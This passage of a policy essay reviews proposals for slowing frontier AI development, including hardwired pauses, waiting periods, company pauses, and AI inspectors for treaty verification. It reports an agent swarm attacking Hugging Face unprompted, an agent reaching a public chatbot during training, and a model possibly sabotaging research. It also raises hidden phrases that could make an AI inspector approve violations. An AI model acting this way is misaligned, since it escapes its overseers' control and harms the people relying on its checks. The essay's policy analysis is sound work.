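A "hardwired pause" would make withdrawal slower. Governments would replace the chips that can train models with chips that can only run them. For example, a chip could have an approved model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) built permanently into its circuits. The owner could run that model but couldn't train another by changing the chip's software. Inspectors could then count chips instead of monitoring what each one computes, which is easier and exposes fewer secrets.

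Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure. A hardwired pause would keep the factories to make the new chips, so a country with its own factories could go back to making training chips much sooner.

The exchange would be hard to carry out. Companies would have to hand in extremely expensive hardware, and any chips they hid would become more valuable as legal ones disappeared. A model built into a chip is also hard to fix. If somebody found a way to make it help with biological weapons, its owner might need a new chip, whereas today a developer can change the software. Restarting would take years, so governments could not quickly end the pause if safety research succeeded early. This matters if long delays do as much harm as Bostrom and Carlsmith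 calculate.

### What the United States could do alone

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe four options that need no treaty. They wrote them in about a week for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and call them tentative.

The simplest way to slow AI development is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

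A looser rule would require companies to spend perhaps 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, so auditors would not have to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable, which is hard to do. If a company hid a project for building stronger models in that share, its rivals would be able to use the work too.

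The government could instead stop companies from using their newest models for AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest waiting about nine months after a model finishes training before using it this way. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, researchers would have models that handle tasks about a fifth as long as the newest models can. This would slow recursive self-improvement and delay the point at which a model could sabotage the research or train its successor to share its aims.

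Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might require each company to keep its risk of causing an existential catastrophe below, for example, 1% per month. A company would then have a reason to choose a safer method even if it was ten times less efficient. But a 1% monthly risk from just one company adds up to 11% over a year. Estimates of such risks also differ so much that a company could probably find an assessor who would approve its plans. Lifland and colleagues concede that this option is the most vulnerable to incompetent or malicious officials.

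They think the US government could require companies to pace development today with almost no preparation, but the law may not allow it. A reader pointed out on the AI Futures Project's blog that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or limits on capability. The government would have to stretch emergency powers that nobody has used to pace a technology. The Supreme Court recently read one of those powers narrowly, ruling 6–3 that it does not authorise peacetime tariffs. Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

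### What Amodei and Altman propose

The heads of two leading AI companies have also made proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

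His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, as banks sometimes give regulators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

On 30 November, Amodei followed with an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let the evaluators in. It would also slow development in two ways. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait.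 A regulator could also stop companies from training or deploying models above a certain capability if their safeguards were not good enough.

If companies have to wait 90 days before using each model to help build its successor, a chain of such models can grow by at most four generations a year, however fast the research becomes. A 60-day wait would allow six, and Lifland and colleagues' nine-month rule only one or two. The wait therefore matters most if AI shortens each round of research from months to weeks, which is the case Amodei worries about. Companies might evade the limit by making a series of small improvements, none large enough to count as a much more capable model. The proposed exceptions for safety research are another weakness, since some safety research also makes models more useful.

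Zvi supports much of the outline but doubts that it would have much effect. A company could satisfy the law with a risk assessment that contained little information, and he notes that Anthropic already keeps separate safety documents for California's law and for its own use. He also reports that AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic similarly redacted METR researchers' most important evidence.

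Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors. That suspicion is reasonable for audits and paperwork, which large companies can more easily afford. It is less reasonable for the waiting period, because a wait imposed on the most capable new models would hurt the leading companies most.

Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that AI will bring great benefits and can be built safely. Zvi replies that the point about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody.

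Hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. These limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. For the first, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

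Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the n tokens of a test passage the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

and a lower number is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that gives each a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

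Perplexity is a precise measure but a poor basis for a legal limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its model much more capable without appearing to approach the limit. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI publishes.

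Altman and Brockman do not say who would enforce the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### What the companies have done

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that companies and countries might one day need more time, that competition discourages each of them from slowing down alone, and that they lack the means to slow down together.

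The letter shows that many people building frontier AI want the option of a slowdown, but it is much weaker evidence of how many would accept a particular one. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, signed it but commented that pacing would work only if done internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Soon afterwards, in August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The September pause followed several incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI says the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it does not know whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

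Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei, the company's CEO, said no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others.

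Anthropic is also testing a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Up to 26 such waits would fit into a year, so the rule would limit only extremely fast self-improvement. It is more useful as a test of whether a company can separate safety research from other research and follow such a rule.

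These actions disprove the simplest version of the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance" in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, and said that Elon Musk would never slow down. Within six months, two of the leading companies had chosen to stop important work, though no law or treaty required it.

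But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI acted after its agents had misbehaved, so its pause is weak evidence that a company would stop before something went wrong. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, although six weeks is only 6–12% of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would be valuable. Anthropic also continued smaller experiments, so the delay may set its next model back by less than six weeks.

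When Anthropic delayed its next model, its rivals did not have to do the same. Only a day before Anthropic announced the delay, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, a company could take a few six-week delays and keep its position, but it would probably lose that position if it kept delaying while others continued.

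### Would a worldwide limit last?

Barnett (2026) argued in August, in *The Closing Window*, that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide they want to. He bases his analysis on the draft agreement, which he helped write. The same tools would help with milder measures, because slowing or steering training also requires knowing who is doing it.

Governments' greatest advantage in slowing AI development is that few companies can make advanced AI chips. A handful of factories produce nearly all of them, using machines and memory from a few suppliers. New manufacturing methods usually take decades to mature, so a rival industry is unlikely to appear suddenly. Governments could keep this advantage by allowing chipmaking equipment to be sold only to countries likely to accept inspections later.

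Chips that companies have already sold are harder to control. Smugglers leave few records, and a government that expects a future ban may build up a secret stock. Most AI computing power is still in a small number of large data centres, but the risk depends on the number of chips outside them, not their share of the total. If 1% of ten million chips were missing, those 100,000 chips would be enough to train a frontier model by Barnett's figures.

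Barnett recommends building location checks into new chips, so that they work only if their location can be verified. One method measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal from a trusted computer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. The checks would not cover chips already in use, and they would have to withstand attack by a government that owned the chip.

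Better algorithms are a bigger problem, because they weaken any limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a training run that takes a cluster of 16 H100s two years today could be matched on the same cluster in about 27 days three years from now. Barnett cites other estimates of up to a sixtyfold reduction a year, which would cut the time to 12 days after only one year. A limit on training therefore can't last long unless governments also restrict research. Restricting research may be the least popular part of the plan and the hardest to verify, because a research team is much easier to hide than a data centre.

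People might also learn to train a large model across many clusters, each small enough to be legal. Frontier companies already publish research on doing this efficiently. Governments could respond by lowering the permitted cluster size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but either measure would require monitoring far more people.

The hardest situation to reverse is one where somebody has already trained a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models occupy about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A country could sincerely delete the dangerous model and still be unable to prove that no copies remained. And if the model could do AI research by itself, interviewing human researchers would no longer reveal whether the work had stopped.

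Barnett classifies these losses by how easily governments could recover from them. He considers algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of chips and society's dependence on AI difficult to reverse. He considers a country's refusal to accept inspections reversible because its leaders can change their minds. In the START nuclear treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of each other's weapons despite deep mistrust.

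A worldwide agreement must also deal with countries that never join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China halted, with no enforcement elsewhere, the halt would last about two years before someone else caught up. They propose offering reluctant countries security and access to permitted AI, then imposing sanctions, and as a last resort allowing members to disrupt a forbidden project by other means. Barnett includes military force among these. Relying on such threats could start a war, particularly if the evidence of cheating was ambiguous.

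He argues convincingly that the window is closing but gives little indication of when it will close. Chips are spreading and algorithms are improving, but he acknowledges that nobody knows how much of either would be too much. He concludes that governments should act early, because they may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. That is a good reason to take modest steps, such as tracking new chips and supporting research on monitoring, but a weaker reason for an immediate halt, whose drawbacks would begin at once.

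### Would a slowdown give China the lead?

Many people oppose an American slowdown because they expect China to continue at full speed and overtake the United States. In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published an estimate that Chinese laboratories trail American ones by six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 months if they could not follow American work.

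The figure for the current gap is close to the average of about seven months that the research institute Epoch AI finds by comparing the public release dates of similar models. The larger figure comes mainly from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and based on past trends, this should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress then estimates that Chinese laboratories recover half of this, about 6.5 months, through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

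ChinaTalk puts the benefit of following the leader somewhat higher. A lab a few months behind can also buy training data more cheaply, copy methods that others have shown to work, or steal secrets.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how long the American lead would last during a slowdown. If American progress ran at half speed and Chinese progress continued unchanged, a lead of 6.5 months would last 13 months. If American companies stopped completely, it would last 6.5 months, close to Scher and colleagues' estimate that an American pause would gain about six months.

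But Chinese progress would probably slow too, because Chinese laboratories would have less new American work to copy. Lifland and colleagues also argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones. If so, the lead would shrink more slowly than this arithmetic suggests.

The effect also depends on which limit the United States chose. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power, which supports a 13-month lead, is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, the lead it supports would fall to just under ten months. The stricter rule would leave only 5% of computing power for improving models. If laboratories now use half for that purpose, the rule would cut that amount tenfold, and the lead it supports would eventually fall to about two months.

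Delaying the public release of finished models would have the smallest downside. If American companies released models six months later, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer to copy them, so the gap between the two might hardly change. But this would not slow the development of more capable AI inside the companies.

The estimate has several weak points:

- The evidence on distillation is thin. The Institute for Progress relied on a few cases, such as experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and other estimates vary considerably.
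- Release dates probably understate the American lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months first. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months.
- Distillation may be becoming harder. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests its new protections have cut the data people can harvest by 90–99%. If that lasts, Chinese laboratories will depend less on American models, and an American slowdown would do less to hold them back. But resellers still offer access, and users can still see the actions a model takes when it writes software.
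- Chinese laboratories might make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms. ChinaTalk's author doubts this, because laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments.

Despite these uncertainties, the United States could probably slow down for several months without losing its lead. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up less than a quarter of the estimated 6.5-month gap, even if every American company copied it and China did not slow at all. An American halt lasting years would exceed that gap, so it would need China's participation. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, writing about an earlier pause initiative from Anthropic, agree that both countries would have to take part. They also see the initiative as a way for Anthropic to strengthen its market position.

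Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly committed to limiting frontier training. In September, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The White House has instead asked AI companies to accept voluntary controls, including evaluation by outsiders. China's government calls for international cooperation on AI safety and in 2025 proposed a global organisation to promote it. But it objects to American restrictions on the chips China can buy.

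When Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further discussions. This resembles the first stage of Scher and colleagues' plan, though neither government has described it as a step towards a halt. American policy may also change. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI are growing.

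## Where do the two strategies help each other, and where do they conflict?

A slowdown lasting years would need China's participation, and neither China nor the United States could easily check whether the other was complying. The records that would prove a data centre was obeying the limits also contain some of its owner's most valuable secrets. An AI system could help by reading those records and reporting only whether the owner had kept the rules. A slowdown could in turn give governments more time to adopt AI governance tools, but some ways of slowing AI would also stop people from building better ones.

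### An inspector that keeps secrets

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes using a capable AI model as a go-between for parties who don't trust each other. The parties agree in advance on which answers it may give. For example, if two companies wanted to know which of them had more computing power, the model could answer only "first" or "second". The model must not retain their data, and the system around it must keep the data from leaking in any other way.

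*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, an undated working draft, describes how one country could check another's data centre in a similar way:

1. Devices on the network cables copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. They turn it into hashes, short codes that would change if anyone altered the data, and send only the hashes to the inspecting country. The owner keeps the data.
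2. The inspecting country picks some hashes at random. The owner must produce the matching data, and can't substitute something harmless because its hash would be different.
3. The data go into a sealed computer room inside the data centre, which has no outside connection except a few tightly controlled links.
4. Computers in the room run the same job again, to confirm that the model the owner declared really produced the recorded output.
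5. An AI inspector reads the job and judges whether it broke a rule, for instance by training a banned model.
6. The room releases an answer in a form that both countries have agreed on. If the inspector found nothing wrong, this might just be the list of hashes it checked.

The inspector has to be an AI partly because there is too much for a person to read. If one in every 10,000 of a data centre's jobs breaks the rules, the inspecting country would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen jobs for a 95% chance of catching a violation. At ten minutes a job, that would take a person 5,000 hours. A human inspector would also learn the owner's secrets.

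Mistakes could be a bigger problem than the workload. If the AI inspector wrongly flagged one innocent job in 1,000, those 30,000 checks would turn up about 30 false alarms and only three real violations. A government might abandon the treaty over a software error, or a cheat might claim that a real violation was a software error. The two countries would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate an alarm.

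The inspectors that exist are much simpler. The working draft describes one by Hausenloy and Li, who had Anthropic's Claude use a server's power use, temperature and similar measurements to judge whether it was training or running a model, and how large the model was. Another system, Agentic Witnessing, has a language model read private files and answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Researchers don't yet know how well such inspectors would withstand a government trying to fool them.

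Companies have also tested some of the secure computing an inspector would need. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) discusses a pilot with AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, that ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave. An enclave is a protected part of a computer meant to keep its contents private even from the operator. Nothing ran until both parties had approved it, and the protection added less than 5% to the computing needed. But AVERI had to accept some proprietary code it could not inspect, and Google's own services verified that the enclave was running the right software. A rival government wouldn't accept that arrangement, though an auditor on good terms with Google might.

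### Why both sides have to trust it

The data centre's owner needs to know that the inspector won't leak anything, and the inspecting country needs to know that the inspector won't approve a violation. A computer that both sides trust would solve this, but nobody knows how to build one. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip without adding any parts, by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, and that even an electron microscope would almost certainly not reveal the change. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

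The working draft therefore proposes putting at least three computers in the sealed room. The owner trusts one, the inspecting country trusts another, and a third party supplies a third. An answer leaves the room only if all the computers agree, so no single sabotaged computer can leak secrets or send out a false verdict.

This protects against bad hardware better than against a bad AI inspector. Under the draft's security rules, a country should distrust any software it didn't make itself, unless someone can prove mathematically that the software does what it should. Nobody can do that for a large language model. If each country brought its own inspector, the owner's inspector could approve everything, and constant disagreements between the inspectors would stop the system from working. If they shared one, either country might have found a hidden phrase that makes it approve a violation.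 The problem is much smaller for rules that ordinary software can check, such as whether a model is on an approved list.

Shared inspectors would also be unusual for a treaty between two countries. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In 58 of the 61 two-party mechanisms, the parties inspected each other. Larger treaties use neutral bodies more often because mutual inspection becomes unmanageable (Uppsala University, 2026). If each of 20 countries inspected all the others, they would need 380 separate arrangements. An AI treaty that began with the United States and China could start with mutual inspection but would probably need a neutral body as more countries joined.

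Even a perfect inspector can inspect only the data centres it knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats the search for hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips as a separate task. AI could help with that search by comparing satellite images with electricity records, but countries would still have to agree on who could visit a suspicious building.

### More options, but the same politics

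In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith lists other ways AI could make a slowdown easier. Better forecasts might make a developer more cautious, and AI negotiators might find deals that people missed. AI could also help design export controls, make promises more credible, and develop cyberattacks to shut down dangerous projects. He argues that people who dismiss a slowdown as unrealistic may be thinking too much about the options available today. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) similarly argues for investing in verification now, because it could make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk.

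AI inspectors might also help countries end a slowdown. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted evaluation might let an international body approve the next stage of development without seeing a country's technical secrets. But deciding whether a new system is safe enough takes judgment, unlike checking the fact of whether a training run exceeded a limit. If an inspector answered only "yes" or "no", the other countries could not check its reasoning.

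Carlsmith's main caveat is that restraint is "an especially political problem". It depends on the decisions of people and institutions, so adding a lot of AI labour may help less than it would in technical safety research. A government that signed a treaty might still use the inspection tools for other purposes. To be confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, inspectors might have to monitor what researchers everywhere were working on. Carlsmith finds this much scarier than monitoring chips, even if AI helped protect people's privacy.

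### What tools gain from a slowdown

A slowdown helps most when a tool exists but governments are slow to adopt it. In the earlier example, a dangerous capability arrived in month 24, but governments didn't have the protective tool in use until month 39. Finishing the tool early brought that forward to month 35, still 11 months too late. Slowing AI by a year alone would delay the capability to month 36, still three months before the tool was in use. Doing both would put the tool in use one month before the capability arrived.

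But this works only if the slowdown doesn't also delay the tool. If the tool needed a model that the slowdown delayed by a year, governments wouldn't start using the tool until month 47, and the 11-month gap would remain.

AI tools could also make waiting safer by reducing other dangers in the meantime, as Carlsmith points out. How much this matters depends on whose interests count. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and use Carlsmith's rough figures for other dangers. If governance tools halved the existential risk from wars and pandemics, someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival should accept almost seven more years of delay. Someone who cared only about people now alive should accept about seven more months. Most of their losses from waiting would be ordinary deaths, so medical AI would change their answer more than better diplomacy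 would.

How much the two strategies help each other also depends on timing. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but still can't overpower humanity. If people can sustain only a short slowdown, he thinks this is an especially good time for it, because they would have powerful AI to work with. He adds that AI may become useful for coordination before it can do alignment research, so a slowdown meant mainly to improve institutions might come earlier.

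Waiting for the sweet spot is also dangerous, because nobody can be sure of recognising it and the AI systems available then would be good at speeding up AI research. Carlsmith acknowledges that people are right to be sceptical of a developer who races ahead and promises to slow down at the last moment. An earlier slowdown might also make a later one easier, because governments would already have built the inspection system and practised using it.

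### Restricting some AI and rewarding the rest

Several proposals try to slow dangerous AI without holding back useful tools. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, the philosopher William MacAskill criticises plans to put all frontier training under one international project, because they would stop companies from building the most helpful AI as well as the most dangerous.

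MacAskill would restrict only training runs that exceed a compute threshold and aim at a dangerous capability. The main such capability is automating AI research or chip design, because he thinks the speed of AI progress after that point would cause most of the other problems. He would also include the ability to help make catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Only the international project could do these runs, but companies could do other large ones.

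He thinks this is enforceable because very few companies can afford training runs above the threshold. Auditors could test each model repeatedly during training, or supervisors could work inside the company. Breaking the rule could lead to prison, and companies that followed it could still make large profits. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race because they would get many of the benefits of advanced AI.

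Governments would also pay for what MacAskill calls "artificial wisdom", which includes AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation and negotiation. They could offer grants and prizes, or promise to buy a system that doesn't exist yet. A government might promise $500 million for AI that beats the best human forecasters on 1,000 new policy questions, and pay nothing if nobody succeeds. Such a contract would be harder to write for policy advice, because it can take years to find out whether the advice was good.

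MacAskill admits that his rule might miss some dangerous capabilities, and that someone might train a permitted model further until it gained a forbidden capability. He compares the rule to laws against fraud, which work without describing every possible fraud. But fraud involves intent to deceive, while a company trying to build a better programming assistant might accidentally create an AI researcher. OpenAI's agents can already do some research tasks that take people several hours, so a strict version of MacAskill's rule would now stop companies from improving AI that writes software. A loose version would allow much of what he wants to prevent.

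### Tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Engineering the future*, from Keep The Future Human, that nobody should build AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. He worries least about systems with only one of these properties, such as AlphaGo, which is extremely capable but only at one game. He thinks systems with two need careful management. He calls the systems he would permit "tool AI". He wants people to make the important decisions, and developers to give numerical guarantees about how often a system will fail.

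Compute limits would still allow many narrow tools. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, took about 100,000 times less computation than GPT-4. If GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, as outside estimates suggest, AlphaFold took about 2 × 10²⁰. MIRI's draft treaty would begin to require approval at 50 times that amount.

Governance tools are less likely to be narrow. An AI mediator has to understand law, economics and the people it is talking to, so it must be both general and capable. Under Aguirre's scheme, it would then need to have little autonomy. He concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. For example, a programmer could repeatedly ask an AI that only gives advice what to do next, and have other software carry out each answer.

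Carlsmith suggests training models to be poor at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Either might make AI safer, but a model that plans poorly or won't recommend actions would be much less useful as a policy adviser. He also expects people to give up more of AI's benefits under this approach than Aguirre hopes.

### Preparing now and deciding later

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the ability to regulate well later. It calls for audits, whistleblower protections, government testing of models, and secure ways to share information between agencies and allies. Developers would also have to report on their most advanced models. An earlier American proposal for such reporting would have required roughly five companies to send an email every few months.

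Winter and Bullock oppose a moratorium. They doubt that restraint in democracies would reduce the danger if authoritarian states continued, and they think governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for instance, Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly irrelevant. But Winter and Bullock ask people who want a moratorium to support their proposals anyway, because these are more likely to become law soon. The same preparation would help an agency buy and check AI tools, and give it some of the staff and information it would need to enforce a slowdown.

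They also want agencies to be able to update the definitions in AI laws. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have lowered the threshold much faster than the legislature could have passed another bill. A slowdown that relied on a fixed compute threshold would have the same problem.

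The main difficulty with this approach is deciding when to stop preparing and act. Barnett argues that governments may become unable to restrain AI as chips spread and algorithms improve, so they could lose some of the options they are preserving. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if the danger becomes imminent. They also favor "if-then" triggers, but choosing a trigger requires the kind of prediction they think governments do badly.

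### Competing for people, attention and models

Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on preparing for AI. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing could be worth its price, given the stakes. That may be true of money, but nearly any project would pass this test, so it doesn't help decide which project should get the few people able to do the work. AI verification is already short of staff, and its engineers could also work on secure negotiation tools. Governments might therefore start with secure computing systems that can be used for both verification and negotiation.

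Political attention is also scarce. A bill that funds testing will usually pass more easily than one that limits training, and after passing it legislators may feel they have dealt with AI. But testing could also persuade them to do more if it reveals something alarming enough.

Governance tools can also leave a government dependent on the companies it wants to restrain. Hausenloy and Li's inspector runs on Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies a slowdown would restrict. A government could avoid this dependence by running a model whose weights are public, since no company could withdraw or secretly change the government's copy. But publishing the weights of more powerful models would conflict with a slowdown, because users can usually remove the safety measures, as Keep The Future Human warns. As a compromise, the company could give the government a private copy, which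 independent experts could examine before anyone relied on it.

### What each limit would do to a tool

The conflict over training depends on how governments choose to slow AI development. The table shows how four of the limits would affect a tool that runs on an existing model, a tool that needs a new frontier model, and an automated AI researcher.

| Limit | Tool built on an existing model | Tool that needs a new frontier model | Automated AI researcher |
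|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket compute limit | Allowed | Blocked if training the model would exceed the limit | Same block on new models, though a weaker version could run on an existing one |
| MacAskill's rule | Allowed, and could win a grant or prize | Allowed if the developer isn't trying to automate AI research | Only the international project could train it above the compute threshold |
| Waiting period | Allowed | Allowed at once, because the wait applies only to AI research | Has to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build a more capable model |
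| Hardwired pause | Allowed if governments approve its model for the new chips, but hard to improve | Blocked until factories make training chips again | Could suggest ideas, but couldn't train a new model |

A tool built on an existing model would remain usable under all four limits, though a hardwired pause would make it hard to correct. Besides limiting compute, MIRI's draft treaty would ban research that makes general AI more capable, which might include some work on improving governance tools.

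The limits differ most for tools that need a new frontier model. MacAskill's rule appears to protect these tools, but only if developers can improve a model's judgment about policy without also improving its judgment about AI research. If the two improve together, regulators would have to either allow a model that is also better at AI research or block it and lose the better policy advice.

A waiting period doesn't require regulators to separate the two abilities, because it restricts what people do with a model. A ministry could start using a new model on the day of its release, while the company waited 90 days to use it for AI research. Of the four limits, this one interferes least with governance tools, but it is also the weakest. Inspectors would have to check how the company's own researchers were using the model.

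### Do useful tools need better models?

Even a strict limit on training would do little harm to AI tools for governance if the models of late 2026 are good enough for the job. If they aren't, a long moratorium could give governments plenty of time but leave them with inadequate tools.

Existing models are clearly good enough for some work. The best bots now forecast about as well as professionals, and the Habermas Machine, using models that are now more than two years old, did better than amateur mediators. Aguirre thinks that current AI could also help mediate disputes and summarise what a city's residents want, and that the tools are missing because the market won't pay for them.

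He also quotes Michael Webb, a former DeepMind economist, who thought AI could still have powered 20 or 30 years of very strong economic growth if developers had stopped making models larger than GPT-4 but kept refining what they had. Webb was guessing about the economy and did not test governance tools, but the models he was discussing were much weaker than those of 2026.

A better model wouldn't remove some of the main obstacles to improving governance with AI, such as slow legislatures and rival governments' distrust of each other's software. More capable models can even make worse forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute found with epidemics.

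The case for better models is strongest where the work depends on judgment. METR's staff found no use for the AI evaluations that models designed, and AI has been less accurate on the conditional forecasts that matter most for comparing policies. More capable models might help with both. They might also make AI negotiators less likely to flatter their clients, but that may depend more on progress in alignment.

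AI progress could help or hinder treaty inspection. A more capable AI inspector might be harder to trick, but the systems it inspected would also be improving, and it is unclear which would improve faster. A slowdown could make inspection easier by keeping the inspected systems unchanged while engineers improved the inspector with better training examples and more testing.

A fairly cheap experiment could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could take one tool and measure how much it improves with a newer model, then compare that with how much it improves when they keep the old model but add better data, software and further training. The tests would need to include hard cases, such as conditional forecasts and negotiators who lie. If the improved old model performed nearly as well as the newer one, a limit on new frontier training would do little to hold back that tool. But the experiment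 would work better for forecasting than for advice on a treaty, where people might not know for years which model had given the better answer.
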